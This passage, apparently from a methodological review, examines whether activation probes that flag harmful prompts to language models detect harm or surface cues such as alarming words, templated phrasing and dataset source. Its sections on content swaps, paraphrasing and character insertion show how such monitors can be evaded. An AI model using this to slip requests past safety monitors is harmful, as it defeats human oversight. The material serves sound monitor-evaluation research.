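| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

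The probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and only the largest model kept its full advantage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. Tsatsos would have missed this with only the Alpaca prompts as harmless examples, because every probe separated those from the toxic prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.944.

A probe's lead over word counts is also weaker evidence on a new dataset than on the original one. A word counter trained on "kill" and "stab" has no weight for "strangle" if that word never occurred in training. A language model represents the three words similarly, so a probe can apply what it learned about "kill" and "stab" to "strangle". It would then beat the word counter while still detecting only alarming words, though a wider range of them. The same caution applies to a result from Li and colleagues, whose probes for harmful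 requests had AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.886 on prompts from an outside source, where TF-IDF had 0.607.

Results vary considerably between studies. Sadhu and colleagues fitted their score on ten of eleven datasets, most of them about safety, and tested it on the remaining one. Averaged over all eleven held-out datasets, their score and TF-IDF both had an AUROC of 0.728. Their score is the difference between class averages from about ten labelled pairs per dataset, so a fully trained probe might have done better.

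A baseline that accounts for similar words would help to separate these explanations. *Structured but Silent* (2026), a study of probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, includes one based on sentence embeddings. These are vectors from a separate small model that places texts with similar meanings close together. On the main test, accuracy was 94.0% for the Llama-3.1-8B probe, 83.3% for word counts and 84.1% for sentence embeddings. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, accuracy fell to 60.5%, 38.6% and 37.3%, respectively. The probe's lead over both baselines roughly doubled, which is hard to explain by synonyms alone, but its own accuracy fell by about a third.

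### Counting false alarms

At the default threshold, the probes in the table flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The roughly 2% of mislabelled prompts that Cui and colleagues allow for in OR-Bench can't explain the difference. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. More than half of their training prompts were harmless ones with alarming words or topics, but including these didn't solve the problem on a new benchmark.

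Wang and colleagues found higher rates with probes whose usual training recipe has hardly any such examples, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. At those rates, the probes would be unusable as filters for questions of this type, but phrasing may account for some of the flags. XSTest's safe prompts are mostly short questions, and so are many harmful prompts in benchmarks such as ForbiddenQuestions. A simple control is to measure how often the probe flags similar questions without the trigger word, such as "How do I restart a Python process?" Only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to the word.

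Running the probe on XSTest's 200 unsafe contrasts as well makes it possible to compute an AUROC and distinguish a bad ranking from a misplaced threshold. The small number of prompts limits precision, since with 250 safe prompts a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports a much better result, an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested, for separating harmful prompts from XSTest's safe ones. Its detector measures how unusual the direction of a prompt's activation is. A detector that responded only to alarming words could hardly score this well. But if the harmful prompts came from a different source, a detector could still score perfectly by separating XSTest prompts from the rest. The cleanest comparison is between XSTest's own safe and unsafe prompts, as in Tsatsos's experiment, because the same people wrote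 both in the same style.

General test sets may also lack the trigger words relevant to a particular product. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that frequently flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. A developer whose users include biologists should collect harmless questions with those terms, since a probe that rarely flags "kill a Python process" may still flag "culture a pathogen".

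A threshold set on one dataset works poorly on another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. The OR-Bench prompts get lower scores, but overfitting probably also contributes to the gap. The new threshold must be above 0, because it catches fewer toxic prompts than the default of 0 does. But at AUROCs around 0.9, a threshold halfway between two classes with similar spreads catches only 80% to 85% of the unsafe prompts, so catching 90% should require a threshold below 0. This mismatch is most likely because the XSTest scores came from prompts the probe was trained on. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 prompts almost perfectly, and it then gives them more extreme scores than it gives new prompts. Setting the threshold on prompts not used for training avoids this error, but it doesn't correct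 for the shift between datasets.

### Deleting the telltale words

Another way to test whether a probe depends on particular words is to remove them. *The Illusion of Intent*, listed at ICML 2026, does this for probes that detect malicious intent in tool-using language models. According to its abstract, removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models.

An AUROC this low means that the scores still separate the two classes well, but in reverse order. Multiplying each score by −1 would give an AUROC above 0.90. If the probe had lost its information, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

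In the two-feature model from the previous section, where the score is h + 2c, removing the cue from the harmful prompts lowered the AUROC only to 0.74. To bring it down to 0.10, c would have to fall to about −5 in the harmful prompts, far below its average of −2 in the harmless ones. Removing the cue isn't enough to do this in the model, because something has to push the harmful prompts' scores below those of the harmless prompts.

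Several things could cause this. The harmless prompts may keep some predictive words after the harmful ones have lost theirs, as in the last row of the earlier table, where the AUROC was 0.03. Or deletion may leave broken sentences that are unlike anything in the training data and happen to get very low scores, in which case the probe is partly responding to the damage. Either deleting the same number of random words from the harmful prompts or deleting words from the harmless prompts at the same rate would reveal this.

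A programming error can have the same effect. Some safety classifiers give high scores to safe text and others to unsafe text, and mixing the two conventions turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05. Sadhu and colleagues caught one such reversal during development by checking every AUROC against a reference implementation. Such an error is unlikely here because the same probes had an AUROC of 1.0 before the deletion.

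The result is good evidence that the deleted words largely determined the probes' scores, but much weaker evidence about what else the activations contain, since a new probe trained on the edited prompts might still separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The abstract also reports weaknesses when harmful and harmless prompts share vocabulary, and proposes training on such pairs. A later section covers this repair along with the others.

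Removing textual evidence sometimes has a smaller effect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes meant to detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out text that reveals the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting.

### Decoding the probe's direction into words

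A final check, known as the logit lens, uses the probe's weights to produce a readable list of tokens. To predict the next token, a language model rescales its last activation x and multiplies it by a matrix with one row u_v for each token v. The product u_v·x is the token's score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Replacing x with the probe's direction w gives each token a score u_v·w, and the highest-scoring tokens make up the list. If the probe standardises its inputs, each weight must first be divided by the standard deviation of its coordinate, so that w is in the same units as x.

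Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained probes on safe and unsafe responses in four models and decoded them into tokens. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly half of the top 20 tokens were obscenities, and the list also included "immoral" and "hypocrisy". Pythia-2.8B's list had a few insults, along with "warning" and "justification". The lists for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B were mostly fragments of words and code, such as "blackColor".

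Tsatsos decoded the difference between the average unsafe and average safe activation on XSTest into tokens, with similarly mixed results. The top tokens for Qwen2.5-14B included "anonymous", "rape" and "contraception", and those for Qwen2.5-32B included "dispose". The two smaller models gave unreadable fragments. The lists contained no refusal words such as "sorry", which is mild evidence that the difference doesn't simply represent an upcoming refusal. Tsatsos calls the analysis exploratory and bases no conclusions on it.

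That caution is justified, because the list shows which words the model becomes more likely to write when its activation moves along w, whereas a developer wants to know which words in a prompt raise the probe's score. For a probe on a middle layer, the list is an even rougher guide, because later layers would also transform the activation before the model produced a word. A probe that detects obscenities would be expected to give an obscene list, but a probe that detects harm might give one too. An unreadable list doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In the two models where the safety direction gave only fragments, Tsatsos found that other directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, did decode into recognisable content.

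Decoding is therefore most useful for finding words to test. The text-only baseline gives a more direct list, since the words with the highest log(p_v/q_v) best predict harm in the training prompts. A developer can write harmless prompts with words from both lists and count how many the probe flags.

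## Swapping the content and changing the phrasing

A probe that flags more of XSTest's safe questions than of Alpaca's instructions may be responding to the questions' length, topic or form rather than their alarming words. To help isolate the cause, a developer can run a counterfactual test, which changes only one thing about a prompt and compares the probe's scores for the two versions.

If a harm probe detects harm, its score should fall sharply after a content swap, which replaces the harmful content with harmless content and keeps the phrasing. The score should hardly change after a paraphrase, which keeps the content and changes the phrasing.

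### Contrast sets and rewritten reviews

The method is older than harm probes. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test examples from ten datasets. Most edits changed the correct answer but kept any accidental features of the original. They then measured how often a system got the original and all its edited versions right, which they call contrast consistency. BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly judged the sentiment of 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones. It got both versions right in 77.8% of cases.

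A grammar parser had a consistency of only 17.3% on sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the task is to identify whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks". When the words after "with" were edited so that the correct answer changed, the parser nearly always gave the same answer as before.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where guessing gets about half. The same kind of network trained on the rewritten reviews got 89.1% of those right and only 62.5% of the originals, so the rewritten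 reviews weren't simply harder.

### The content swap

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to harm probes in three steps:

1. They trained probes on activations from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The training data for each probe combined Alpaca or Dolly with one of four harmful datasets: AdvBench, HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct or JailbreakBench.
2. They told GPT-4o to replace dangerous terms in the harmful prompts with harmless words that look or sound similar, such as "book" for "bomb". The grammar and the number of words had to stay the same, and the result had to make sense.
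3. They ran the probes on the swapped prompts, which a good probe should now treat as harmless.

The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the swapped prompts as harmless, although they were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data. The type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma's activations, logistic regression and a small neural network also got only about 23% to 30% of the swapped prompts right.

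The caption of the results table in the 2025 preprint is confusing because Wang and colleagues write that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", although the accuracies for those prompts are low. The low accuracies mean that the probes often kept flagging prompts after the harm was removed. In the later discussion, Wang and colleagues count "benign" as the correct answer for a swapped prompt and describe the errors as false alarms.

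To test whether the phrasing was responsible, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the swapped prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, telling it to keep the meaning but change the sentence structure and the way the instruction was given. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes flagged before and after paraphrasing.

| Model | Harmful dataset | Flagged after swap | Flagged after swap and paraphrase |
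|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

After the paraphrase, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on templated phrasing.

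### Other explanations

Wang and colleagues don't report checking the labels of the edited prompts, so some of the flags may be correct. For example, GPT-4o could turn a request for a bomb that gets past airport security into a request for a book that gets past airport security, which still sounds suspicious. But failed swaps can't explain most of the result. Suppose a share e of the swaps left the prompt harmful, the probe flags all of those, and its false positive rate on the rest is f. The probe then flags e + (1 − e)f of the swapped prompts. If f is 10%, e would have to be about 72% to produce a flag rate of 75%, and GPT-4o is unlikely to have failed that often at such a simple task.

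Odd wording is a more plausible problem. A harmless word that resembles "bomb" won't always fit the sentence. Wang and colleagues give "How to make a bread" as an example of a swap, and their instructions to GPT-4o misspell the replacement for "launder money" as "lauder clothes". Scores for such odd sentences are hard to predict. The paraphrasing instructions also asked for text that flows naturally, so GPT-4o may have repaired the odd wording while changing the phrasing, and either change could have lowered the scores.

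Another problem is that most of the swapped HarmBench prompts are probably edits of prompts that the probes saw in training. Every HarmBench accuracy after the swap is a multiple of half a percentage point, as expected from a test on 200 prompts. HarmBench has only 400 text prompts, so a held-out fifth would contain at most 80. A probe can partly memorise its training prompts, and a version with one or two words changed may be close enough to get the same label. A paraphrase is further from the original, so memorisation would produce the same results as reliance on phrasing. Splitting the data first and editing only the held-out prompts would rule out this explanation.

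The paraphrases may also resemble the harmless training data, because one OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's instructions and another, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases. If the probe treats their shared style as a sign of harmlessness, almost anything GPT-4o rewrites freely will look safe. One control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite held-out Alpaca prompts in the style of AdvBench. A probe that relies on AdvBench's phrasing should flag many of these, even though GPT-4o wrote them and they are harmless.

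In all of these explanations except failed swaps, the probe still relies on something other than harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surface features strongly affect these probes, but weaker evidence that instructional phrasing is the cause. This matters for fixing the probes because more varied phrasing in the training data wouldn't stop a probe from detecting GPT-4o's style.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that the swapped prompts lay close to the originals. Their plots show only the directions in which activations vary most. Harm could still be easy to read from a direction with less variation, so the plots add little to the case against the probes.

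### Edits that keep the harm

Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they replaced words with synonyms. Their probes' AUROC fell by 0.7 percentage points, and they had set the limit for passing at a 15-point drop. This need not conflict with the paraphrase result, because Li and colleagues changed individual words, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the form of the whole request.

The synonym test has several limits:

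- Only 820 of the 4,000 items had a rewrite that kept the meaning. Nothing guarantees that the other 3,180 would behave the same way.
- The rewrites left the text around each request unchanged, including item numbers that correlated with the label. Li and colleagues themselves note that passing the test doesn't rule out reliance on those numbers.
- A synonym for an alarming word is usually alarming too, so a probe that responds to "kill" will probably respond to "murder" as well.
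- AUROC can't reveal a uniform shift in the scores, which could still change the number of flags a lot.
- The pass limit is generous. A probe whose AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.85 would pass.

Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", and this applies here too. A failure reveals a problem, but a probe that passes may still fail on kinds of edit that the test didn't include.

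Cruder edits can have larger effects. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) inserted spaces or underscores into 151 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The AUROC of a probe on Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and to 0.721 with underscores. The language model itself could still tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. It picked the harmful request correctly, whichever request came first, in 146 pairs with spaces and 144 with underscores, compared with 144 before the edits.

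As a control, Schwarz also edited the function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). The AUROC was then 0.821, so editing alone had little effect. But the probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the inserted characters made every request longer than that. Schwarz acknowledges that this truncation may explain some of the fall.

### A test with all four versions

Wang and colleagues tested harmful prompts in their original phrasing, and harmless prompts in both the original and a new phrasing. They didn't test harmful prompts in the new phrasing, so their results can't show how strongly harmful content affects the probe compared with phrasing.

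A complete test needs four versions of every prompt. In the illustrative example below, a developer wrote all four versions for 200 prompts and counted how many the probe flagged.

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Write a tutorial on how to forge a signature." **190 flagged (95%)** | "I want to forge a signature. What do I do first?" **150 flagged (75%)** |
| Harmless | "Write a tutorial on how to forge a horseshoe." **140 flagged (70%)** | "I want to forge a horseshoe. What do I do first?" **20 flagged (10%)** |

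This probe responds to phrasing almost as strongly as to harm. Harmful content raises the flag rate by 25 points in the original phrasing (95% − 70%) and by 65 points in the new phrasing (75% − 10%), an average of 45. The original phrasing raises it by 20 points for harmful prompts (95% − 75%) and by 60 points for harmless ones (70% − 10%), an average of 40.

Without the count of 150, the developer would see only that removing the harm lowers the flag rate by 25 points and that changing the phrasing then lowers it by another 60. The developer could easily conclude that phrasing matters more than twice as much as harm. That would be correct if the missing count were 30 instead of 150, because the average effects would then be 15 points for harm and 70 for phrasing.

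The comparison depends entirely on two of the four versions. Write a and b for the flag rates of harmful prompts in the original and new phrasing, and c and d for those of harmless prompts. The average effect of harm minus the average effect of phrasing is

[(a − c) + (b − d)]/2 − [(a − b) + (c − d)]/2 = b − c

In the example, this is 75% − 70% = 5 points. In Wang and colleagues' six paraphrase tests, c was between 64% and 79%. They don't report what share of the paraphrased harmful prompts the probes flagged. If that share was higher than c, harm mattered more than phrasing on average.

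Harm also raises the flag rate by 25 points in the original phrasing and by 65 in the new one. Part of this difference comes from counting flags, because a prompt just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. The original phrasing alone puts 70% of prompts over the threshold, so harm can add at most 30 points. If the scores in each version are normally distributed with the same spread, the flag rates imply that harm raises the average score by 1.1 standard deviations in the original phrasing and by 2.0 in the new one. This difference is still there, but it is smaller than the flag rates suggest. Developers should therefore report average scores as well as flag rates.

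Both requests in the example contain "forge", so the alarming word can't explain the effect of harm. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's swaps usually removed the alarming word along with the harm, so a fall in the score after such a swap could come from either change. To measure the word's effect separately, the developer can add it as a third factor, which makes eight versions of each prompt.

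### Checking the edits

A content swap should change a prompt's label but keep its phrasing, while a paraphrase should change the phrasing but keep the label. Both kinds of edit need checking, and a person who can see the original will tend to read the intended meaning into the edited version. It is safest to mix all the versions together and have people label each one separately, without knowing its source or the probe's score.

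Kaushik and colleagues used this kind of check for pairs of sentences. Three workers from a new group labelled each edited pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data. For the film reviews, they read every rewrite and rejected about 2%. Paid workers with clear instructions made these edits, so a developer who uses a language model instead should expect some failures too.

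A language model can do the labelling more cheaply. Language models generated Schwarz's 450 matched pairs, which include all 151 from the spacing test, and Schwarz labelled them by hand. A different model then judged all 900 requests one at a time, without seeing those labels, and agreed with 94.2% of them. Schwarz excluded the 18 pairs in which the model contradicted a label and recalculated the AUROCs, which changed by at most 0.023. Label errors therefore probably had little effect on the results, unless Schwarz and the model made the same mistakes.

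The phrasing was a bigger problem. Schwarz had also asked the judge whether the two requests in a pair had the same topic and the same form. The judge found the same topic in 92.9% of pairs, but the same form in only 72.1%. When the form differs, a difference in scores might come from the phrasing rather than the harm. Reversing the order of the two requests also changed at least one of the judge's answers in 49 of the 450 pairs, so it is worth asking in both orders.

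A text-only baseline is another way to check what the edits changed. The developer trains a word-count classifier on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest. Schwarz's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the main set of 70 pairs, so the harmful and harmless requests still differed systematically in their words. Some difference is unavoidable, because the wording has to make one request harmful and the other harmless. But if the most predictive words have nothing to do with harm, such as "please" or "overview", the edits have introduced a new cue.

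Finally, the edited prompts shouldn't be harder to judge than the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested this on members of their own team who hadn't written the edits. On film reviews, they got 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited versions right. On one reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so those edits probably made the questions somewhat harder. For harm prompts, the same test would show whether people find sentences like "How to make a bread" confusing.

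### Comparing scores within pairs

For each pair, subtract the harmless version's score from the harmful version's. A positive margin means that the probe ranked the pair correctly. Schwarz summarises the margins as

pair ranking = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Pair ranking can be much higher than the AUROC, which compares every harmful prompt with every harmless one. If a topic raises the scores of both versions equally, its effect cancels within the pair but not between pairs. Schwarz trained a probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on the 70 main pairs. It ranked 58 of them correctly, a pair ranking of 0.83, but its AUROC was only 0.70. At the threshold chosen on the original data, it flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. A good pair ranking shows that the probe responds to the edit, but not whether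 any single threshold would work.

Paired data also need a paired confidence interval, because the versions of a prompt tend to get similar scores. For flag rates, only the prompts whose flag changes contribute to the difference. Let u be the number that the probe flags only in the first version, v the number it flags only in the second, and n the number of prompts. The difference in flag rates is (u − v)/n, and its standard error is approximately

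√(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

In the example, the probe flagged 190 of the 200 harmful prompts in the original phrasing and 150 in the new one. Suppose it flagged 42 only in the original phrasing and 2 only in the new one. The difference is 40/200 = 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(44 − 8)/200 = 3 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 14 to 26 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 3.4 points.

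The same formula can test whether harm affects the probe more than phrasing does, which depends on b − c. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, the probe flagged 30 only in the harmful version with new phrasing and 20 only in the harmless version with the original phrasing. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −2 to 12, so 200 prompts are too few for the developer to tell which effect is larger.

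The bootstrap is more general and also works for average scores and AUROC. The developer draws 200 prompts at random from the 200, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each prompt together, then recalculates the result. The developer does this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Schwarz used 10,000 draws of whole pairs.

Copies of the same request should also stay together. One of Li and colleagues' test sets had 1,000 rows but only 700 distinct texts. When they resampled by text instead of by row, 25 of 50 comparisons were inconclusive, up from 23.

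None of these intervals accounts for the choice of edit. When two workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study rewrote the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either changed. A different paraphrase of a prompt could also get a different score. Writing three or four paraphrases of each prompt and averaging their scores reduces this variation, and the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the wording.

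## Holding out whole datasets and generating models

Editing prompts tests only the cues that a developer thinks to edit. Prompts from one source also share many small patterns that nobody has listed, such as typical openings, punctuation and topics. A developer can test for all of these at once by keeping a whole source, either a dataset or a language model that writes prompts, out of training and then evaluating the probe on prompts from that source.

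### Why a random split hides the source

A random split puts prompts from every dataset into both the training set and the test set, so a probe that detects AdvBench prompts instead of harm still classifies AdvBench's test prompts correctly.

Fomin's benchmark shows how well a classifier could do by recognizing only which dataset each prompt came from. The benchmark contains 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Suppose the classifier scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset. It would be right about every prompt in the entirely malicious and entirely benign datasets, which make up 61% of the benchmark. In the mixed datasets, it could only pick the more common label. Given the datasets' sizes and label shares, it would get about 90% of all prompts right and have an AUROC of about 0.97.

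Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, where each random fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The probe may well do more than recognise sources, but any further ability could account for less than 0.03 of its AUROC on this test.

If the test dataset is missing from training, the imaginary classifier has no entry for it. It would probably treat the new prompts like those from the training dataset they most resemble, and could get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong.

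### How to run the test

The leave-one-dataset-out test goes as follows:

1. Remove prompts that occur in more than one dataset, and merge datasets that share a template. Fomin merged two sets of password-extraction attacks because they used the same system prompt, which left 17 datasets. An audit also found a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts.
2. Pick one dataset and train the probe on all the others. Use only those others to choose the layer, the penalty and the threshold.
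3. Score the dataset that was left out. If it contains both classes, record the AUROC, recall and false positive rate. If it contains only one, record whichever of the two rates applies.
4. Repeat this for every dataset.
5. As a control, train a second probe with part of the dataset included, and compare both probes on the rest of it.

In symbols, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the dataset, f₋ᵢ is the probe trained without it and M is the chosen measure. With 17 datasets this means training 17 probes, which takes a few minutes each for logistic regression.

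The control matters because some datasets are harder than others. If a probe catches half of a benchmark's harmful prompts even after training on that benchmark, holding the benchmark out explains little of the low recall.

AUROC can't be computed on a dataset whose prompts all have the same label. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) therefore scores nine benchmarks of malicious prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, against one shared pool of harmless prompts. This distinguishes a bad ranking from a misplaced threshold, but the AUROC then depends on the pool. A probe trained on the pool's datasets can recognise them, and a pool of plain instructions makes any probe look better than a pool of alarming but harmless questions would.

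The other common solution is to pool the scores from all the held-out datasets and compute one AUROC. The scores come from different probes, which may not share a scale. Suppose two datasets each contain one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful and harmless prompts score 2 and 1 in the first dataset, and 0 and −1 in the second. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is 3/4, because the second harmful prompt scores below the first harmless one. Such shifts matter to a developer who must use one threshold for all traffic, but they don't mean that the probe has lost the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones of the same kind.

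### A drop on every model

Fomin ran the test on four models and reports pooled AUROCs:

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, so one of its three numbers is probably slightly off. Fomin chose the layer with the highest leave-one-dataset-out accuracy for each model, so the held-out results may be a little too high.

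Six of the datasets have official test splits, which makes something close to the control in step 5 possible. These are the accuracies on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play, mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
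| Enron | company emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | context manipulation, mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | prompt injections, mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result looks like a shortcut, although this is an inference. LLMail, another dataset in the benchmark, consists of emails containing malicious instructions. Including Enron in the training set adds thousands of harmless emails. Without them, the probe treats an email layout as a sign of an attack and flags 17% of ordinary company emails.

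Accuracy also fell on mixed datasets, which contain both labels, by an average of 12.5 points across five of the six. Fomin left the sixth out of this average because it is 95% malicious. Mixed datasets can have their own cues too, for instance if the malicious prompts follow one template and the benign prompts another.

But leaving out a dataset can remove a whole kind of attack from training, along with any shortcuts. Mosscap supplies the benchmark's password-extraction attacks, so a probe trained without it has never seen one. Some of the 20-point drop may come from that unfamiliarity. Whatever the cause, the gap shows how much a random split overstates performance on new sources.

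The pooled AUROC is weak evidence of how well harm probes work, because more than half of the malicious prompts are instructions hidden in emails, code and other data, and about a fifth are attempts to extract a password. AdvBench and HarmBench together contribute 920 prompts, less than 2% of the malicious total. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the default threshold, recall was 90.8% for AdvBench and 42.8% for HarmBench when each was left out of training.

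AdvBench's good result may be partly due to HarmBench, which borrows from it. When Fomin left out both, recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the hidden-instruction datasets together, made at most one point of difference compared with leaving them out one at a time. Developers should therefore treat benchmarks that borrow from each other as one source. But here too, leaving out both benchmarks removed the plain harmful requests as well as the style the benchmarks share.

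Recall also depends on which token the probe reads. Reading the last token of the chat template instead of the last token of the user's message raised HarmBench recall from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered LLMail recall from 71.4% to 29.1%.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. The standard deviation of accuracy was 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about one point across cross-validation folds. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the type of probe. This variation gives an average over 29 datasets a standard error of about five points, so swapping a few datasets could easily change the average. A developer comparing two probes should first take the difference on each dataset, then average the differences.

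### Naming the dataset from the activations

A probe can rely on a prompt's source only if the activations encode it. Fomin trained a classifier to name the source dataset. It was 89% accurate on the raw activations and 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, whereas always naming the largest dataset would be right for 14% of prompts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, which makes a probe's weights easier to interpret. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active for a given token.

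The high accuracy isn't surprising, because many of the datasets, such as Enron emails and attempts to extract a password, differ in content as well as style. The accuracy also shows only that information about the dataset is available, not that the harm probe uses it. To test whether it does, Fomin took the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets and found that 9.2% of the probe's weight vector lies within them, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions out of 4,096.

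However, this overlap is hard to interpret. Harm helps distinguish AdvBench from Dolly, so a classifier that identifies datasets will use any available information about harm. Even a probe that detected only harm would then overlap with the classifier's directions.

### The retention score

Fomin also looked for individual features whose weight depends on a single dataset. Let w be a feature's weight in the probe trained on everything, and w₋ᵢ its weight in the probe trained without dataset i. The feature's retention is

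r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

so it records the worst case over all the held-out datasets. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.50 in the full probe, 0.52 without Enron, 0.48 without AdvBench and 0.015 without Jayavibhav. If its other weights all stay near 0.50, its retention is 0.015/0.50 = 0.03. One real feature in the study fell to 3% in this way when Jayavibhav was left out, even though it was active much more often in malicious prompts than in benign ones. If a weight changes sign, the ratio is negative and Fomin sets it to zero.

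Features with a retention below 0.5 count as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, shortcuts made up 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 features failed. Eight were active about equally often in malicious and benign prompts, and the other six were at least 1.5 times as active in malicious ones. A developer who looked only for features that don't separate the classes would have missed those six.

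Removing all 14 features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 point. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying much the same information, and doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap. Standard methods for making a classifier ignore differences between datasets didn't close the gap either.

Redundancy also makes retention less reliable. If two features are nearly identical, a small change in the training data can move weight from one to the other. The first feature then has low retention, even though the probe scores every prompt about the same as before. A feature for a real kind of harm can also have low retention if only one dataset contains that kind of harm.

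The opposite error is more serious for harm probes. Alarming words are common in nearly every harmful benchmark, so a feature that detects them would have a retention close to 1 whichever benchmark was left out, and the probe would also do well on each held-out benchmark. Holding out datasets reveals only the cues that differ between them, so it can't replace tests with XSTest or edited prompts.

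### Wang and colleagues' transfer test

Wang and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, always Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair. Wang and colleagues then tested them on Dolly, which is harmless, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged, which should be low for Dolly and high for the other two. B marks probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, and F marks those trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

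| Model | B: Dolly | B: HarmBench | B: AdvBench | F: Dolly | F: HarmBench | F: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
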